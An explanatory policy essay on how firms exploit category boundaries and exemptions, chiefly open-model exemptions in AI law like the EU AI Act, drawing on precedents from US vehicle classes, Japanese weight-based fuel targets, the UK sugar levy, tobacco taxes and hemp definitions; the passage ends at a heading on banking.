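# How firms exploit category boundaries when regulation exempts open AI models

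## How an exemption for open AI models can be gamed

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) exempt developers from some duties if they publish their models for anyone to download and use. The best-known example is the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, which waives some of its requirements for models released under a free and open-source licence. The usual reason for such an exemption is that open publication helps researchers and smaller firms, who can study a model or build on it without paying its maker. But the exemption also gives every developer a reason to look open. A firm may publish just enough of a model to qualify and hold back the parts that others would find useful. Firms in other industries have redesigned cars and crops to qualify for lighter rules.

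### What a developer can publish

An AI model is a large mathematical function. Its architecture specifies which calculations the model performs and in what order. Its weights are the numbers used in those calculations, often billions of them, and training sets their values. Training code is the software that runs this process, and training data is the text, images or other material it draws on. Documentation is what the developer writes about the model and its training, such as test results and descriptions of the data. To run the finished model, a user needs the architecture, the weights and some deployment code, but not the training data.

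A developer can open or withhold each part of a model separately. The OECD's *AI openness* gives the examples of a model with public code for running it but private weights, and a model with public weights but little documentation. The developer can also choose whether the licence restricts use. The G7's digital ministers (2026) counted such restrictions among the elements that decide how open a model is, along with its weights, code and data.

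Anyone who has an ordinary program's source code can generally read how it works, change it and rebuild it, but nobody can read from a model's weights what data the model was trained on or why it behaves as it does. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, argue that code and weights without documentation and training data are not enough to secure the freedoms people associate with open-source software, namely to study, modify, share and use it.

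Some companies release no part of a model to the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 4, which customers use by sending requests and getting answers back, while the weights stay under the company's control. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download, which implies nothing about its data, training code or licence. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive licence terms and with code for running them but not for training them. A fully open model comes with all of these parts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model whose weights, training code and evaluation code are available under a permissive licence, and whose training datasets are all public.

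Someone who wants to run an open-weight model privately on their own machine needs little beyond the weights, but a scientist studying how the model came to behave as it does needs more. Ai2, an American research institute, complained in November 2026 that researchers often get only the final weights, without the data, code or intermediate versions they would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Releases that are open but not fully open are therefore the norm, and a law that uses the word "open" has to specify whether it means fully open.

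### Boundaries, and what people do near them

Suppose a town council wants quiet nights, so it requires every café with more than twenty seats to pay for a €5,000 noise inspection. The twenty-seat line is a category boundary because it determines which rules apply to a café. The council uses the number of seats as a proxy, a feature it measures in place of noise because seats are easier to count. The line is also what economists call a notch, a point at which a small change in a product causes a jump in its legal burden, as when adding a twenty-first seat costs the café's owner €5,000.

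Owners can game the inspection rule only because the number of seats is an imperfect proxy for noise and the burden jumps at a threshold (the notch). If seats tracked noise perfectly, an owner could avoid the inspection only by running a quieter café. If the burden instead rose by a few euros with each chair, an owner would gain almost nothing by removing one.

Three owners illustrate the difference between avoidance, evasion and gaming. Anna removes two of her twenty-two seats, which makes the room calmer. This is avoidance, and the council has no reason to object. Boris has thirty seats and carries ten of them down to the cellar whenever an official visits, which is evasion and is unlawful. Clara replaces most of her chairs with standing tables and fits in twice as many customers. She has saved €5,000 without breaking any rule, but the street is louder than before. This is gaming, which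 legal scholars also call "avoision" because it falls between avoidance and evasion.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) turns this idea into three tests and uses them to identify ways firms might game the EU AI Act. The conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run contrary to the law's intent, and leave the firm better off than ordinary compliance would. Clara's conduct meets all three tests. Boris breaks the letter of the law, and Anna does nothing contrary to the council's intent.

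The tests are harder to apply to an AI law than to a café, partly because it can be unclear whether a firm has complied with the letter of the law. When Yew and colleagues wrote, no court had interpreted the Act, and they conceded that some of their strategies might prove implausible once courts did. A firm that relies on a generous reading of "free and open-source licence" may later discover that it never qualified for the exemption and had been out of compliance all along.

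Intent is the most contestable of the three. The Act's preamble justifies the open-source exemption by its contribution to research, innovation and economic growth, but the Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep the market fair for small firms. One release can serve some of these aims and defeat others. Yew and colleagues count it as possible gaming when a large company gives a model away to make its rivals' products worthless, which they call "AI dumping". This seems right if the drafter wanted more competition, but it is much less clear if the drafter only wanted more models in public hands, since the public does get the model. A bad motive therefore cannot settle whether a release is gaming unless we also know what the exemption is for.

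Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. The 17% figure deserves little weight because it dates from 2021, three years before the Act took effect. Fines for the worst violations reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, which gives firms a reason to avoid the burden while obeying the letter of the law. But competitors can use whatever a firm releases. An exemption for open models should therefore most tempt firms that make their money from something other than the model and firms that can qualify while withholding the valuable parts.

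### Where in a law the gaming happens

Yew and colleagues sort the possible moves into three tiers by how much of the law still applies to a firm if its move succeeds.

The tier called scope covers moves that let a firm avoid the law altogether. The EU AI Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, so a firm might place a human between the system's output and the final decision, then argue that the system only gives advice. The risk may hardly change, because people tend to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

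In the exemptions tier, the law covers the firm's activity, but a provision lifts some or all of the duties. Exemptions for open models belong here, along with exemptions for scientific research. Yew and colleagues use whaling as the historical case for this tier. International whaling rules exempted scientific research, and Japan used the exemption to kill about 330 whales a year for what it called research.

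In the last tier, categories, the firm accepts that the law applies but tries to be placed in a less strictly regulated class. A developer might keep a model just below the amount of computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk, its label for the most capable general-purpose models. This can overlap with the exemptions tier, because a model with systemic risk also loses the open-source exemption. A developer who stays below the threshold therefore keeps both the lighter rules and the exemption.

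Yew and colleagues describe several ways a firm could game the open-source exemption through "open-washing", which is presenting a model as open while withholding parts or permissions that people take openness to include. The firm could hold back components or documentation, or put the download behind a sign-up form or a restrictive licence. Yew and colleagues also raise some possibilities that, by their account, nobody had yet studied. A firm might let anyone download the weights of a model that is so expensive to run, or needs such specialised hardware, that hardly anyone else can use it. Or it might release the weights without the safety filters and watermarking tools that a European business would need to deploy the model sensibly.

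These are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues say that there was little documentation of firms gaming the Act when they wrote in 2025, so they rely on precedents from other fields. A precedent can show how firms respond to a certain kind of boundary, but not how often AI developers will respond the same way.

### Perverse innovation

In *Perverse Innovation*, the legal scholar Burk (2015) describes one such precedent from farming. The European Union regulated genetically modified crops, meaning plants that breeders had altered with recombinant DNA techniques, which insert or change chosen genes. Growers needed approval to plant them, and the EU had approved only one application in two decades. Foods made from these crops had to carry prominent labels, and shoppers avoided those foods.

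According to Burk, seed companies switched to exposing seeds to radiation or to chemicals that cause random mutations, then breeding from the plants that happened to have a useful trait, such as resistance to a herbicide. The resulting "mutagenic" crops had altered genes, but because no one had used recombinant DNA to make them, they escaped nearly all regulation under the rules as they stood in 2015. Burk sees no sign that they are safer than recombinant crops. He thinks anyone worried about unknown harms should, if anything, worry more about mutagenic crops, because their mutations are many and unpredictable, while recombinant changes are few and deliberate. Growers had to withdraw some mutagenic varieties because their levels of natural toxins had risen.

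Burk calls this "perverse innovation", meaning technical ingenuity used to get round a rule. Yew and colleagues cite the crops as an example of a move in the scope tier, but say only that it "perhaps" defeated the law's intent. Their hesitation is reasonable, because the seed companies gamed the rule if the EU wanted caution about altered genomes in general, but gave the public what it asked for if the EU was responding to unease about one particular technique. Burk's short essay gives no figures on how much of the shift in breeding the regulation caused.

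Burk doubts that regulators can close such loopholes, and he argues that some circumvention does good. His evidence here is patent law. A patent's text defines what its owner controls, so competitors have a standing incentive to develop a substitute that falls just outside it. Lawyers call this "inventing around", and the US appeals court that hears patent cases has praised it as a benefit of the system, because the substitute may be a real addition to what people can make. Burk thinks society may be better off when the ingenuity produces something new, but that effort spent only on dodging the rule is a net loss. Written Description's *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), a post on a blog about patent law, points out that the same resources might have done more good elsewhere. Burk would have regulators design some loopholes on purpose and penalise trivial workarounds, though the post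 reports that he admits this is hard to do.

His distinction matters a good deal for open models, because the drafter of an exemption may well hope that firms will cross the boundary, whereas the EU did not set out to push crop breeders towards radiation. A company that had planned to sell access to a model might instead publish the weights, code and data because the exemption makes this cheaper. It would have redesigned its product to escape a legal burden, just as the seed companies did, but nobody would have reason to complain. Evidence of gaming therefore has to come from what firms publish under the exemption, since a rush of firms into it is not evidence in itself.

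### Two ways to get it wrong

Drafters of an exemption need to write conditions that a developer can meet only by giving the public the benefits the exemption is meant to secure.

One risk is that the exemption covers releases that give the public little. A firm can post weights that only a handful of companies can afford to run, under a licence that bars its competitors, and still be exempt. The public then loses some protection and gets almost nothing in return. Rivals that comply in full also bear costs that this firm avoids.

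The other error is to exclude honest open developers, which is easy to do while guarding against open-washing. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Requiring every exempt developer to publish all its training data would exclude this broadcaster. Banning all licence restrictions would exclude BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration. Anyone can download BLOOM's weights, data and code, subject to some limits on use. Paris and colleagues point out that some licences restrict use to prevent misuse while keeping many of the benefits of openness.

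Tightening a condition usually keeps out more firms that are gaming the exemption, but also more developers that are open. For example, Yew and colleagues list sign-up forms as an open-washing technique, and a firm could use one to turn competitors away. But the developers of *Apertus 1.5*, who published about as much as anyone could ask, also put a gate in front of their downloads. Forbidding all gates would deny Apertus the exemption, while permitting them all would extend it to firms that approve only their friends. A better proxy can sometimes avoid this trade-off. The condition could, for instance, restrict whom the developer may refuse instead of whether it uses a form.

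The two errors also differ in the harm they do. If a legislature exempts a firm by mistake, it can still demand the missing paperwork later, but it cannot recall the model because, according to the OECD article, a developer effectively loses control of weights after publishing them. The opposite mistake is harder to detect. A small developer who cannot meet the conditions may decide not to publish a model, and any count of the exemption's harms will miss models that were never released.

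## How car makers responded to vehicle classes and weight limits

Car makers have designed vehicles around the boundary between passenger cars and light trucks since the 1970s, and this is far better documented than similar behavior by AI developers. US fuel-economy law requires the new vehicles a maker sells each year to reach a minimum average number of miles per gallon. The minimum is lower for light trucks, a class that includes pickups, vans and many sport-utility vehicles. In model year 2004 it was 20.7 miles per gallon for light trucks and 27.5 for passenger cars. A lower minimum makes sense for a pickup that hauls gravel, because it will always burn more fuel than a family car.

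Because each target applies to an average, a maker can sometimes raise both its car and truck averages by moving one model between classes. Suppose a maker sells eleven pickups that get 18 miles per gallon, too few to meet the truck target, and twelve small wagons that get 24, which lower its car average. If the wagons are counted as trucks and all 23 vehicles each drive one mile, they burn 12/24 + 11/18 = 1.11 gallons, for a truck average of 20.7 miles per gallon. The trucks now meet their target and the car average has risen, although no vehicle uses less fuel.

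### The seats that made a car a truck

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 523.4 Passenger automobile* defines a passenger car by its purpose, as a vehicle made primarily to carry up to ten people. Purpose is hard to measure, so *§ 523.5 Non-passenger automobile* lists features that put a vehicle in the other class. A vehicle qualifies for off-road use if it meets four of five measurements, such as 20 centimetres of clearance under the body, and has either four-wheel drive or a maximum loaded weight above 6,000 pounds. A vehicle also qualifies if it can carry more than ten people, has living quarters or an open cargo bed, or has more space for cargo than for passengers.

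Until model year 2012, a vehicle also counted as a truck if its owner could remove the seats with only simple tools, leaving a flat floor from where the frontmost of those seats had been to the back of the vehicle.

In a March 2000 letter to the car maker Saab, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, explained where this provision came from. When the agency drafted its definitions in 1976, vans with removable seats were built on heavy, truck-like chassis and could carry as much as a pickup, so removable seats were a reasonable sign that a vehicle was built for work. The agency kept station wagons, whose seats folded down, in the car class, partly because folded seats still take up room and partly because wagons were built on car chassis. Although the chassis mattered to the agency's reasoning, the provision mentions only the seats and the floor, so a car maker could meet it with a vehicle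 built on a car chassis.

In 1980 Chrysler asked the agency to make sure that its future compact passenger vans would be classed as trucks. The agency replied that large passenger vans already counted as trucks because their rear seats could be removed. That answer probably helped the minivan market grow. Twenty years later Chrysler launched the PT Cruiser, a small, tall hatchback that also counted as a light truck.

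The PT Cruiser was classed as a truck because its rear seat came out altogether and left a flat floor. Public-interest groups objected to the provision that made such vehicles trucks when NHTSA asked for comments on its rules, and the agency's summary of their objections, published in December 2003, gives the PT Cruiser as an example. Secondary accounts disagree about the reason. Work Truck's *Bush Administration Could Redefine 'Car' and 'Light Truck'* (2003), relaying a *New York Times* report, comes closer than Written Description when it points to seats that "fold flat to create a truck bed", but folding was not enough. Saab had asked NHTSA about a planned five-seat car whose rear cushions came out while the seat backs folded or slid forward. The agency answered that it would be a passenger car, because much of the seat would stay inside and occupy cargo space. Written Description credits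 an innovative "footprint", the area between a vehicle's four wheels. This cannot be right, because footprint entered the fuel-economy rules for passenger cars only about a decade after the PT Cruiser went on sale, and it affects how demanding a vehicle's target is, not whether the vehicle counts as a car or a truck.

The agency later rewrote the condition. Seats that fold now count, but only in vehicles with at least three rows of them as standard equipment, so a two-row car like the PT Cruiser would no longer get in this way. A maker can still add a cramped third row. Another sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations deals with a cruder trick. If a vehicle is sold with a second-row seat, its cargo space must be measured with that seat in place, even if the maker calls the seat optional. (Ford's imported vans raised a related question in customs law.)

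It is unclear whether the PT Cruiser was a case of gaming. It met the letter of the rule, and Chrysler benefited. But owners could remove the seats and carry a washing machine home, and car makers told the agency that buyers wanted versatile vehicles. Chrysler might have made the seats removable under any rule. To judge how much a boundary changed what an industry built, we need to look at many cars and have some idea of what makers would have built without the boundary.

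### Cars that pile up at a line

The US Gas Guzzler Tax, a federal charge on inefficient passenger cars, has notches, or points where a small change in fuel economy changes the tax sharply. The tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 for one rated at 22.4. Fuel-economy labels on new cars also have notches because the ratings are rounded, so 29.4 appears as 29 and 29.5 as 30. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, studied both policies and found that makers adjusted their cars' ratings precisely to just qualify for the better treatment.

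Here the makers improved fuel economy, which the policy targeted, but only slightly. Going from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves about two gallons of fuel over 10,000 miles. It also saves $1,000 in tax, far more than the fuel is worth.

Economists call this pattern bunching, because products pile up just on the favourable side of a cut-off. They can use it to measure a rule's effect because most product features vary smoothly without one. Engineering alone would not explain why a market had four times as many cars at 1,520 kilograms as at 1,510. If a market does, and a rule changes at 1,520, the surplus is a fair estimate of how many cars the rule has shifted to that weight.

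Japan's fuel-economy targets depend on weight, and they drop at set cut-offs as cars get heavier. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used government records of every new vehicle configuration on sale from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 a year. They sorted the configurations into bins 10 kilograms wide and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each bin, leaving out the bins at the cut-offs. The curve estimates how many configurations would have been at each cut-off if the target had not changed there, and the surplus is the number above that estimate.

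This first estimate is slightly too high because the surplus vehicles would have been lighter without the rule, so the curve should have been higher at those lighter weights. Ito and Sallee therefore moved the surplus back to the weights just below each cut-off and refitted the curve, repeating this until the totals agreed. They calculated a vehicle's added weight as its actual weight minus the weight they had moved it back to. Some of their estimates for ordinary cars follow.

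| Years | Cut-off | Target below and above the cut-off (km per litre) | Vehicles at the cut-off, as a multiple of the number expected | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2008 | 1,270 kg | 16 and 13 | 2.5 | 147 kg |
| 2001–2008 | 1,520 kg | 13 and 10.5 | 3.8 | 115 kg |
| 2001–2008 | 2,020 kg | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 | 121 kg |
| 2009–2013 | 1,540 kg | 14.4 and 13.2 | 2.7 | 62 kg |
| 2009–2013 | 1,660 kg | 13.2 and 12.2 | 4.1 | 65 kg |

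At 1,520 kilograms, the curve predicted roughly 104 vehicles over eight years, but there were about 389. The best evidence that the rule caused this clustering is that when the government introduced a new schedule with different cut-offs in 2009, the clusters moved to the new cut-offs. They would have stayed where they were if the cause had been a preference for round numbers or some peculiarity of Japanese engineering.

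Ito and Sallee estimate that the policy made about 10% of vehicle configurations heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Each configuration counts once, regardless of how many cars were sold. The weight gain is probably an underestimate, because the method assumes that no vehicle moved up by more than one weight step. That assumption also explains why the estimated gains are smaller after 2009, when the steps became narrower.

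The added weight worked against the policy. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to anyone they hit. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the extra danger at around $1 billion a year, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Why would a government let the target depend on weight at all? Ito and Sallee write such a rule as

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where e is a car's fuel economy, a is its weight, κ is a constant that applies to every car, and σ(a) is an adjustment that falls as weight rises. A maker can comply by raising e, which is what the government wants, or by raising a until the target comes down to meet the car. With a single target for everyone, extra weight would gain the maker nothing. But a single target would also force very expensive changes on heavy cars while cheap improvements to light ones went unmade. In their model, the adjustment should be steeper when weight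 is a good guide to the cost of complying, and flatter when makers can change weight easily. If makers can trade credits with one another, trading evens out the costs, and the case for adjusting by weight largely disappears.

Replacing the steps with a slope helps less than the café example might suggest. Since 2012, the fuel-economy target for US passenger cars has fallen smoothly as footprint grows. Car makers have no reason to stop at a particular size, so their models should not bunch at one. But each increase in footprint still lowers the target a little, so makers still have an incentive to build bigger cars, and researchers can no longer detect it by looking for bunching.

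### A levy that took sugar out of drinks

British soft-drink makers also redesigned their products to cross a regulatory threshold, with a much better result. The UK announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers paid 24 pence a litre on drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on those with less than 5 grams.

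The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* reports that between 2015 and 2019, makers reformulated about 65% of the drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar to bring them below that threshold. By 2019, 89% of the market was below it. Average sugar in the drinks the levy covers fell by 47% between 2015 and 2024. Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction* reports that the volume of these drinks sold rose by 13.5% over the same period, but the total sugar sold in them fell by 39.8%.

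BBC Science Focus' *'Sugar tax' drives down sugar content in soft drinks, study finds* attributes 73% of the early reduction in sugar to makers' new recipes and products, and 27% to changes in what people bought. Coca-Cola and Pepsi kept their sugar, evidently because their makers preferred paying the charge, or keeping loyal customers, to changing the recipe.

The 47% overstates the effect of the levy alone, since some makers had already promised to cut sugar voluntarily. A more cautious estimate comes from a study reported by Medical Xpress (2021), which compared household purchases in March 2019 with an estimate of what households would have bought without the levy. Sugar from all soft drinks, including exempt ones, was 10% lower, or 29.5 grams per household per week, and the volume of drinks had not changed. But sugar from drinks below the line was 15.3 grams higher, because some of them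 had become sweeter. A maker could raise a drink's sugar from 3 grams to 4.9 without paying anything. The levy led makers to sweeten some drinks towards the line as well as to cut sugar in others, although the net effect was clearly less sugar.

The government now intends to lower the threshold to 4.5 grams of sugar and end the exemption for milk-based drinks with added sugar. Food Ingredients First reports that the changes will start in January 2028 and that companies that had already paid to reformulate their drinks to get under 5 grams oppose them. They have a fair complaint about the cost, but if they reformulate again, the public will get drinks with less sugar. In Japan, by contrast, car makers responded to new cut-offs by still making cars heavier than necessary, but at different weights.

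### When reshaping is a failure

A chart of British drinks by sugar content would presumably show a cluster just under 5 grams, much like the clusters in the weights of Japanese cars. Researchers can use bunching to detect that firms have responded to a threshold and to estimate how many did, but not to judge whether the response is a problem.

A boundary's effect depends on whether firms can change the attribute it uses without reducing the harm. Sugar is the harm the levy targets, or very close to it, so a maker that gets under the threshold has to remove some of that harm, setting aside any harm from whatever replaces the sugar. A car maker can get a vehicle into a more favourable category by adding weight, which can make the car burn more fuel, or by making the seats removable, which doesn't affect fuel use.

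Reshaping is a failure only in cases of this kind, though there are degrees. The American cars that were changed just enough to cross a tax line did save some fuel, but very little for the money. A firm might also spend more on a redesign than the reduction in harm is worth, which would be a reason to doubt the size of the charge or the position of the line. The firm would still not have defeated the rule's purpose.

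Drafters can check for this before a law takes effect by looking for the cheapest way to meet each condition. They should expect many firms to take that route, which is welcome if it reduces the harm. If it doesn't, they should find a better proxy. The drafters of the seat provision could have worked out that the cheapest vehicle with removable seats would not look much like a cargo van.

### How far this carries over to AI

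An exemption for open models rewards developers for releasing downloadable weights because this is supposed to let other people run, study or change the model. The test therefore has to be reversed, to check whether a developer can release weights without providing that benefit. This part of the car makers' experience transfers well because it depends on the logic of the rule, not on anything specific to cars.

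In Ito and Sallee's model, a rule distorts an attribute more when firms can change that attribute more easily. Adding 110 kilograms to a car takes engineering, and a maker may have to keep a design for four to eight years. An AI developer can rewrite a licence in an afternoon, but handing valuable model weights to competitors is a much bigger step. Conditions that depend on wording or paperwork should therefore attract more gaming than conditions that require a developer to give something up. Nobody has tested this prediction for AI.

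Using Ito and Sallee's method for Japanese cars to measure how firms exploit an exemption for open AI models would be close to impossible, because there are too few models. Ito and Sallee had about 17,700 records over thirteen years, yet some of their estimates were still too noisy to use. At one cut-off for very small cars, where few cars were heavy enough to matter, the standard error was almost as large as the estimate. Mozilla's review of notable open AI releases covered sixteen.

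Bunching also needs a single scale on which a product can fall just past a cut-off, such as a car's weight in kilograms or a drink's sugar content in grams. An AI model can have public weights, secret data, partial code and a licence with three restrictions, and no agreed formula combines these into one number. A regulator could invent a score, but its choice of weightings would determine which releases fell near the cut-off. Computing thresholds in AI law do provide a single scale, but the number of data points is still limited to the number of models.

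Evidence about whether AI developers game an exemption will therefore look more like the evidence on the PT Cruiser. Someone will have to read the exact condition, find the feature that satisfied it, and compare the release with what the same developer published before the exemption existed. The confusion over seats and footprints shows how easily people can identify the wrong feature.

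## How tobacco, hemp and banking firms used gaps in definitions

The PT Cruiser counted as a truck because of a few words about its seats. American tobacco, hemp and banking firms found similar gaps in legal definitions. In each case, we know which words they relied on and how Congress or a regulator tried to close the gap. The figures are best for tobacco, because the government taxes tobacco products by weight, number or price and records the sales.

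### Tobacco with a new label

In April 2009 the United States raised its tobacco taxes. Smokers had been avoiding the cigarette tax by rolling their own cigarettes or buying small cigars, so Congress taxed roll-your-own tobacco and small cigars at the same rate per stick as factory-made cigarettes. It raised the tax on pipe tobacco far less. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracked the results in *Tobacco Taxes* (2012).

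| Product | Tax before April 2009 | Tax afterwards | Sales, fiscal year 2008 | Sales, fiscal year 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-your-own tobacco | $1.10 a pound | $24.78 a pound | 19.7 million pounds | 5.2 million pounds |
| Pipe tobacco | $1.10 a pound | $2.83 a pound | 3.2 million pounds | 30.5 million pounds |
| Small cigars | $1.83 per thousand | $50.33 per thousand | 5.3 billion | 0.8 billion |
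| Large cigars | 20.72% of the maker's price, up to $48.75 per thousand | 52.75% of the maker's price, up to $402.60 per thousand | 4.8 billion | 10.3 billion |

GAO assumes that a hand-rolled cigarette contains 0.0325 ounces of tobacco, so a pound makes about 492. The federal tax on a carton of 200 was therefore about $10.07 with roll-your-own tobacco and $1.15 with pipe tobacco.

The tax code distinguishes pipe tobacco from roll-your-own tobacco by "appearance, type, packaging, or labeling" and by what consumers are likely to use it for. It sets no physical test, such as moisture or fineness of cut. A GAO official explained that manufacturers could "simply relabel their products". GAO approached fifteen makers of pipe tobacco, and three agreed to talk. All three had switched from roll-your-own tobacco to stay competitive. One had changed the cut, but its representative admitted that this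 made no real difference. Another's representative knew of no difference except the tax. One manufacturer printed three-letter codes on its pipe tobacco to tell customers which cigarettes it resembled, such as MRD for Marlboro Red.

Industry representatives told GAO that most of the new pipe tobacco went into cigarettes. Some shops installed machines that packed the tobacco into paper tubes with filters. GAO's staff used one in Maryland to make 200 cigarettes in about eight minutes for $25, roughly half the price of a carton of discount cigarettes nearby.

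The tax code defines pipe tobacco partly by what consumers are likely to buy it for, but it ties that judgement to the product's look and label, which the maker controls. This let makers claim the lower rate for relabelled tobacco, even though it arguably never qualified, because consumers were buying it to roll cigarettes. The Treasury first responded with a stricter labelling rule. From June 2009, the words "pipe tobacco" had to appear wherever the brand name did, and the packaging could not suggest any other use. Sales unsurprisingly kept shifting, because the rule only required makers to label their product more clearly as pipe tobacco, which they already wanted to do.

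In 2010 the Treasury asked for comments on physical standards for telling the two products apart. Tobacco companies suggested tests based on moisture, cut and variety of leaf, but disagreed about which to use. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025) reported that officials still had difficulty distinguishing the products, partly because the law didn't specify any physical characteristics to check.

Congress acted against the machines with a July 2012 law that counts any business offering customers a cigarette-making machine as a tobacco manufacturer, according to *Cigarette-Making Machines and Other Tobacco Product Machines* (2012), guidance from the Treasury's tobacco tax bureau (TTB). Smokers could still buy pipe tobacco and roll it at home.

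What happened to cigars suggests that a physical test would not have been enough by itself. The tax code separates small cigars from large ones only by weight, at 3 pounds per thousand, or about 1.4 grams each. Officials and campaign groups told GAO that many manufacturers made their small cigars slightly heavier so that they counted as large. On cigars that sold for $50 per thousand, this cut the tax per thousand from $50.33 to $26.38. The extra weight saved tax only on cheap cigars, because the tax on a large cigar rises with its price and exceeds the tax on a small one above about 9.5 cents per cigar. Even so, large cigars grew from about half of all cigars sold in fiscal year 2008 to about 98% in 2024, by GAO's figures. Although inspectors can weigh a cigar, manufacturers can easily change its weight without changing how people smoke it.

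GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2019) estimates that the government lost between $2.5 billion and $3.9 billion in revenue from April 2009 to September 2018 because buyers switched products. The estimate excludes revenue from sales that higher prices would have discouraged. The range reflects uncertainty about how strongly smokers respond to price.

GAO has suggested since 2012 that Congress consider taxing pipe and roll-your-own tobacco at the same rate, which would make the definition matter much less. Congress had not equalized the rates by July 2025, more than sixteen years after the tax rise. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *End Tobacco Loopholes Act* (2025) would do so.

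The vague definitions did not reduce tax revenue while both kinds of tobacco were taxed equally. Similarly, AI developers could use the phrase "open source" loosely as long as no legal benefit depended on it, but an exemption gives them a reason to stretch it. Drafters should therefore avoid conditions that a firm can meet by describing its product differently. This applies most directly to the licence condition. Any developer can call its licence open source, so the condition should depend on what the licence permits people to do. A condition that a model be "for research" would have the same weakness if the developer's own statement were enough to meet it.

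### Hemp and the one substance the law named

Hemp and marijuana are the same species, *Cannabis sativa*. When Congress legalised hemp in 2018, it distinguished the two by their concentration of delta-9 THC, the main compound in cannabis that makes people high. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026), the law defined hemp as the plant and any part of it, including "all derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids, isomers", with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight.

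Sellers found several ways to make an intoxicating product that met this definition. They could use delta-8 THC, a related intoxicating compound that did not count towards the limit. They could sell cannabis flower rich in THCA, an acid that converts into THC when heated, so the flower might pass the test when sold but still intoxicate whoever smoked it. Or they could use delta-9 THC itself in a heavy enough product, because the law limited its share of the weight and not the amount. A gummy with a dry weight of 4 grams could contain 12 milligrams of delta-9 THC without exceeding 0.3%. *THC ban takes effect in days* (Reed, 2026) mentions gummies with 5 milligrams on sale in petrol stations and convenience stores.

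Sales records for these hemp products are not as good as those for tobacco. The U.S. Hemp Roundtable, a trade group, told Reed that stricter limits would eliminate 95% of the products in this market, over $30 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs. The group opposes those limits, so it has reason to quote high estimates. But even a tenth of that revenue would be a large market to result from a definition that named only one compound.

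Kevin Sabet, who leads a group that opposes legal marijuana, told Reed that Congress never meant to legalise intoxicating THC and that the industry exploited a drafting error. The sellers can argue that they did what the law allowed, because its text expressly included cannabinoids and isomers (compounds made of the same atoms in a different arrangement, as delta-8 and delta-9 THC are). The Congressional Research Service's *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent warning letters to some companies, but many of the products stayed on sale.

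In November 2025 Congress rewrote the definition of hemp in the package that ended a government shutdown. The 0.3% limit now applies to total THC, including THCA. The new definition excludes products containing cannabinoids that the plant cannot make, or natural ones manufactured outside the plant. To stop sellers from fitting a large dose into a heavy product, it also limits each container of a finished product to 0.4 milligrams of THC and other cannabinoids with similar effects. A 5-milligram gummy contains more than twelve times that amount. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp*, products that fail the new definition become marijuana or controlled THC under federal drug law.

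The new wording may also have gaps. A container is the innermost packaging that touches the product, so a seller might argue that a box of twenty separately wrapped gummies is twenty containers, each allowed 0.4 milligrams of THC. Congress told the FDA to publish more information on the term "container" within 90 days, along with lists of the cannabinoids that occur naturally in the plant and those with effects similar to THC. The FDA had published none of this by August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

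The limit is low enough to exclude every intoxicating gummy, but it also excludes some oils made with CBD, a cannabis compound that does not intoxicate, because they contain traces of THC that exceed 0.4 milligrams per container. In December 2025, a month after signing the new definition, President Trump ordered his administration to work with Congress on revising it to preserve access to suitable CBD products.

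Congress then delayed most of the change. Trump signed the postponement on 2 September 2026 (Hasse, 2026, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*). The part on cannabinoids the plant cannot make took effect on 12 November, and the rest is due to take effect on 11 December 2026.

The hemp ban may still not take effect. Angell (2026), in *White House Asks Congress To Keep Hemp Products Legal*, reports that in late November the White House asked Congress to keep certain hemp products legal, while fourteen Republican senators urged Trump to let the ban proceed. One proposal, the Hemp Guardrails Act, would raise the THC limit to 1% and require buyers to be at least 21. On 4 December Angell (2026), in *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations*, reported that two senators had rewritten a bill to cancel the ban and regulate the products instead. The gap is much harder to close after eight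 years because Congress has to consider the farmers and shopkeepers who now earn a living from it.

Drafters can avoid this fault by writing the rule around the effect they care about and treating named substances as examples. In an exemption for open models, the fault is most likely to occur in a limit on capability. Suppose a law withdraws the exemption from powerful models but measures power only by the computation used in training. Developers can also make a model more capable by using better training data or letting it compute for longer before it answers, so a model could stay below the limit and still have the abilities the limit was meant to catch.

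Adding "or models with similar capabilities" would fix the wording, but someone would then have to decide which models those are. Hemp sellers have been waiting for a similar decision from the FDA. A late decision would do more harm with AI than with hemp, because the developer may already have published the weights.

### Banks that dropped half of the definition

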